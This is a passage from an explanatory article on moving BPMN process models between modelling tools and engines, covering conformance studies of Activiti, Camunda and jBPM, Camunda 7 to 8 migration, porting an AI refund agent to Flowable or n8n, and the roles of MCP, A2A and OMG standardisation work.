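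Adapting a model to an engine can even remove the person. The tool in *Automatic Generation of Executable BPMN Models from Medical Guidelines* turns user tasks into scripts or service calls so that SpiffWorkflow can run them unattended, then checks that the gateway conditions are unchanged. Converting the tasks this way is reasonable when they look up facts in a patient's record. In the refund process, the same conversion would replace the clerk with a script that fills in "approved", and the check would still pass because the gateway conditions would be the same.

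### Moving a diagram between drawing tools

OMG has a working group for exchanging models between tools. In 2014, OMG wrote on the group's page that smooth interchange "still poses a problem". Since then, vendors have regularly exchanged models in public demonstrations. Camunda's *Why BPMN interchange is so important* (2024) describes one with eleven modelling tools, and BPM Tips' *BPMN Model Interchange Working Group 2026 demo* (2026) announced another for May 2026, with seven tools working on one travel-planning process. These events show that interchange can work when vendors prepare for it.

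In a broader test, Deja imported 931 BPMN files, nearly all exported from 37 tools, into his text notation, tok. The import found errors in 250 files. The most common was a condition that couldn't be parsed as FEEL (121 files), followed by a step outside every lane (66 files). The other 681 files kept every step, name, arrow, pool and lane when converted to tok and back, although for 75 of them Deja first had to remove the mark that makes a process executable.

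So a diagram has a good chance of arriving intact, but Deja compared what the files contained, not what happened when an engine ran them. *A Civil Protection Early Warning System* (2022) reports from practical experience that any tool that followed the standard could be used to design a process, but making it run on Camunda required Camunda's own modeller.

### How much of BPMN engines can run

In the mid-2010s, most products that claimed to support BPMN couldn't run a standard file. Geiger and colleagues examined 45 of them in *On the Evolution*. They couldn't evaluate 25, for example because the vendor had discontinued the product or its licence forbade testing. Another 11 supported BPMN only for drawing, and three relied on extensions or restrictions that made their models substantially non-standard. Of the remaining six, only Activiti, Camunda and jBPM could run tests automatically. *BPMN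 2.0*, a later journal article by Geiger, Harrer and Lenhard (2018), found that three of 47 systems supported the standard's execution format.

*BPMN Conformance in Open Source Engines*, by Geiger, Harrer and colleagues, tested three engines, Activiti, Camunda and jBPM, with small processes that each used one feature of BPMN. Every process wrote its steps to a log, and a program compared the log with what the standard required. The first round had 70 tests covering 27 kinds of symbol or construct. Activiti passed 39, and Camunda and jBPM passed 44 each. Only 30 of the 70 features tested (43%) worked in all three engines.

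Their breakdown also shows how many working features a user would lose by moving from one engine to another:

| From | To Activiti | To Camunda | To jBPM |
|---|---|---|---|
| Activiti (39 features) | – | 0 | 9 |
| Camunda (44) | 5 | – | 11 |
| jBPM (44) | 14 | 11 | – |

Moving from Activiti to Camunda took no effort because Camunda's developers had started from Activiti's code. In a second round of 113 tests on 38 constructs, Activiti passed 51, Camunda 55 and jBPM 59, which was similar to the first round.

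Silent failures are the most worrying for approvals, because a shop might not notice one until a refund went wrong. In the second round, Camunda rejected 24 unsupported features when the researchers loaded the process, but it accepted another 34 and ran them incorrectly. Activiti accepted and incorrectly ran 41 features, and jBPM 31.

The arrows, lanes and gateways of the refund process should have worked in all three engines. Each engine passed four to six of the nine timer tests, but the failures in Activiti and jBPM mostly concerned timers that start a process rather than timers on a task. No engine passed any test of message events, like the one that starts the refund process, because each exchanged messages in its own way. None could run an ad-hoc sub-process. In the first round, Camunda also gave an error when a signal should have interrupted an activity, which is how the supervisor's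 "stop refunds" signal works. Neither round tested user tasks, so the studies can't show whether an approval was portable.

These results are old, since the engine versions date from 2013 to 2015. *Evaluating Support for Implementing BPMN 2.0 Elements in Business Process Management Systems* (dos Santos, Fantinato and colleagues) tested four free systems from around 2018 and found that they implemented only 34.18% of 83 BPMN elements, many of them partially. Neither study tested Camunda 8 or Flowable.

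Camunda and Flowable now both run ad-hoc sub-processes, one of the missing features that Geiger and colleagues thought vendors were unlikely to add. They based that prediction on the three engines having gained only 11 features in about three years. The old percentages are therefore a poor guide to what a current engine supports, but silent failures are still a good reason to test each symbol before relying on it.

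### From Camunda 7 to Camunda 8

Even two engines from the same vendor can need different BPMN files. Camunda will stop supporting Camunda 7 in 2030, and many of its users are moving to Camunda 8. Sunaric and colleagues explain that these users can't simply reuse their models, because each version extends BPMN with its own incompatible attributes. Camunda 7 usually runs inside a Java program, while Camunda 8 is a distributed system that sends work to separate programs. Camunda 8 also lacks some events that Camunda 7 supports.

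Their converter goes through a Camunda 7 file element by element, translates what it can and lists what a developer still has to do. They tried it on 50 process models with 675 elements in total, and Camunda 8 accepted all the results without validation errors. One project of ten models still needed ten manual changes, such as defining correlation keys.

The engine uses a correlation key to match an incoming message to the right case. If a developer chose the customer's name as the key for "Reply received", a photo of one customer's dented coffee machine could end up in the refund case of another customer with the same name. A validation check wouldn't catch this, because the file would be valid.

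Sunaric and colleagues consider conversion between different vendors' engines an open problem. They suggest systematically comparing the major engines' extensions as a first step towards a common set.

### Moving the refund agent

Suppose the shop wants to move the agent version of the refund process from Camunda to Flowable. The vendors' documentation suggests this result:

| Part of the process | After the move |
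|---|---|
| Arrows, gateways, "Review refund" as a user task, 24-hour timer | Carry over as standard BPMN |
| Condition behind "Over €200?" | May need rewriting |
| Who may claim the review, the clerk's form | Developers set these up again |
| The agent's box and the steps in it | Carry over as an ad-hoc sub-process, without the agent |
| Prompt, language model and its settings | Developers set these up again |
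| List of tools | Developers rebuild it |
| Rule for when the agent stops | Developers replace it |

Another engine may read the steps in the box but not offer them to a language model, so the list of tools is harder to move than it looks.

The stopping rule has a similar problem. BPMN has a field for the condition that ends an ad-hoc sub-process, but Camunda's agent ends it by giving a final answer. Another engine would have no instruction to wait for one.

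Flowable has its own kinds of agent, including document, knowledge and orchestrator agents. The orchestrator is the closest match, but it works in CMMN cases. The shop could redraw the box as a case, replace it with a single agent task that hides the tools from the clerk, or have a developer write a program that picks the steps.

Even with the same prompt, the agent may behave differently in the new engine, which may give it different tool descriptions or use a different language model. The shop should keep the prompt, the tool descriptions and a set of test cases in its own files, so it can at least compare the two agents on the same refunds. The approval is easier to move than the agent because the user task and the payment are both outside the box, but someone still has to check that the new agent doesn't have the payment password.

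### BPMN designs rebuilt in n8n

Some teams design a process in BPMN and then build it in a tool with its own format. *AI-Decision Checkpoints for AI-Augmented Business Process Management* (Jalali, 2026) describes a master's course at Stockholm University in which students designed processes in BPMN and built them in n8n. An AI-decision checkpoint is a planned point at which developers decide whether to adopt, adapt, postpone or reject a particular use of AI, and record why. The paper's framework has six checkpoints, from choosing a process to monitoring it in operation.

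The 25 groups, of up to five students each, modelled how an invented bank accepts new customers, simulated the process, and redesigned it in BPMN with Signavio and Trisotech. They then rebuilt the design in n8n with two agents. One extracted data from emailed forms. The other checked each customer against the bank's money-laundering rules, and a person reviewed the cases it flagged.

The simulation changed some of the plans. Several groups had expected the email agent to halve the total time per customer, but found that most of the delay came from the queue for the bank's two fraud investigators.

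In n8n, the students tried to keep the order of steps and the sub-process boundaries. Where the software or the language model couldn't do what the design required, they added steps to validate data, made the language model answer in fixed fields, and created fallback paths for when the AI failed. Several groups also added an explicit human approval to their fraud screening because the language model didn't reliably produce answers in the required format. Their designs had previously required human oversight only in general terms.

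The added approval was an improvement, but someone who had approved only the BPMN diagram wouldn't have known about it. A developer doing the same kind of translation could just as easily leave out an approval. If the shop rebuilt its refund process in n8n, the clerk would have to approve the n8n version too, or at least watch it handle her test cases.

Jalali doesn't quantify how much of each design carried over. The study covers a single course, which Jalali taught, and has no comparison group. It usefully illustrates the workarounds such a translation can require, but can't show how often they are necessary.

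### What MCP and A2A carry

The Model Context Protocol (MCP) and Agent2Agent (A2A) address a different part of the portability problem. MCP standardises how an application offers tools, data and prompts to a language model. If the shop offered its order look-up through MCP, the developers could switch between engines that support the protocol without rebuilding the tool for their agents. A2A lets agents give each other tasks, so the refund agent could ask a courier company's agent what happened to a parcel.

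MCP and A2A carry messages but don't describe a process. A request to pay €500 is equally valid in MCP before and after the clerk's approval. An agent can report through A2A that it needs input, but A2A doesn't determine whether the clerk or the customer should provide it. BPMN can specify this, and an engine can use MCP to make the payment when the token reaches "Pay refund".

According to the Agentic AI Foundation, the July 2026 release candidate of MCP no longer requires session IDs, so any copy of a server can answer any request. This makes servers easier to run and restart, but other software, such as a process engine, has to keep track of pending work, such as a €500 refund that has been waiting for a clerk since Friday.

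Approvals may also be harder to standardise than tool calls. *Agentic AI standards*, an opinion piece published by the Internet Engineering Task Force, points out that communication between a person and an agent, such as the clerk's form, is often specific to that agent.

### Is anyone standardising agents in process models?

Ait and colleagues have taken their BPMN extension to OMG. OMG's *Business Modeling & Integration DTF Agenda* (2025) lists a 45-minute talk by them to the task force responsible for BPMN, in Leeds on 16 September 2025. The task force's December agenda listed the proposal again, as one item in a discussion of future plans. OMG's published agenda for March 2026 didn't list it, but left most of the meeting's business open.

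A new OMG standard normally begins with a request for proposals, which invites companies to submit drafts. None of the agendas up to June 2026 lists one for agents in BPMN. Two other OMG task forces were considering agents by then. OMG's *Artificial Intelligence PTF Agenda* (2026) allotted half an hour to "Agentic AI- possible Standard", and OMG's *Analysis & Design PTF Agenda* (2026) listed "Agent & Event RFPs?". Agendas show what a group planned to discuss, not what it decided, but these entries suggest that the work was at a very early stage.

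A request for proposals can come long before a finished standard. OMG's Business Modeling & Integration Domain Task Force expected submissions for a standard on statistical data in late 2024, but in December 2025 it was considering whether to extend the deadline to May 2026.

Outside OMG, *Agentic Case Management Notation* (2026) is a working draft that adds agents, tools and confidence levels to CMMN. It is labelled an open standard, but OMG hasn't adopted it. An AAIF working group on agents in multi-step business processes covers handovers, roles and guarantees about the state of a case. BPMN already covers some of this for people and programs.

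The Eclipse Foundation is developing a common programming interface for agents in Java, which may make agents easier to move between Java systems. It will probably let developers define workflows in Java code "as opposed to XML", so the clerk may still have no diagram to read.
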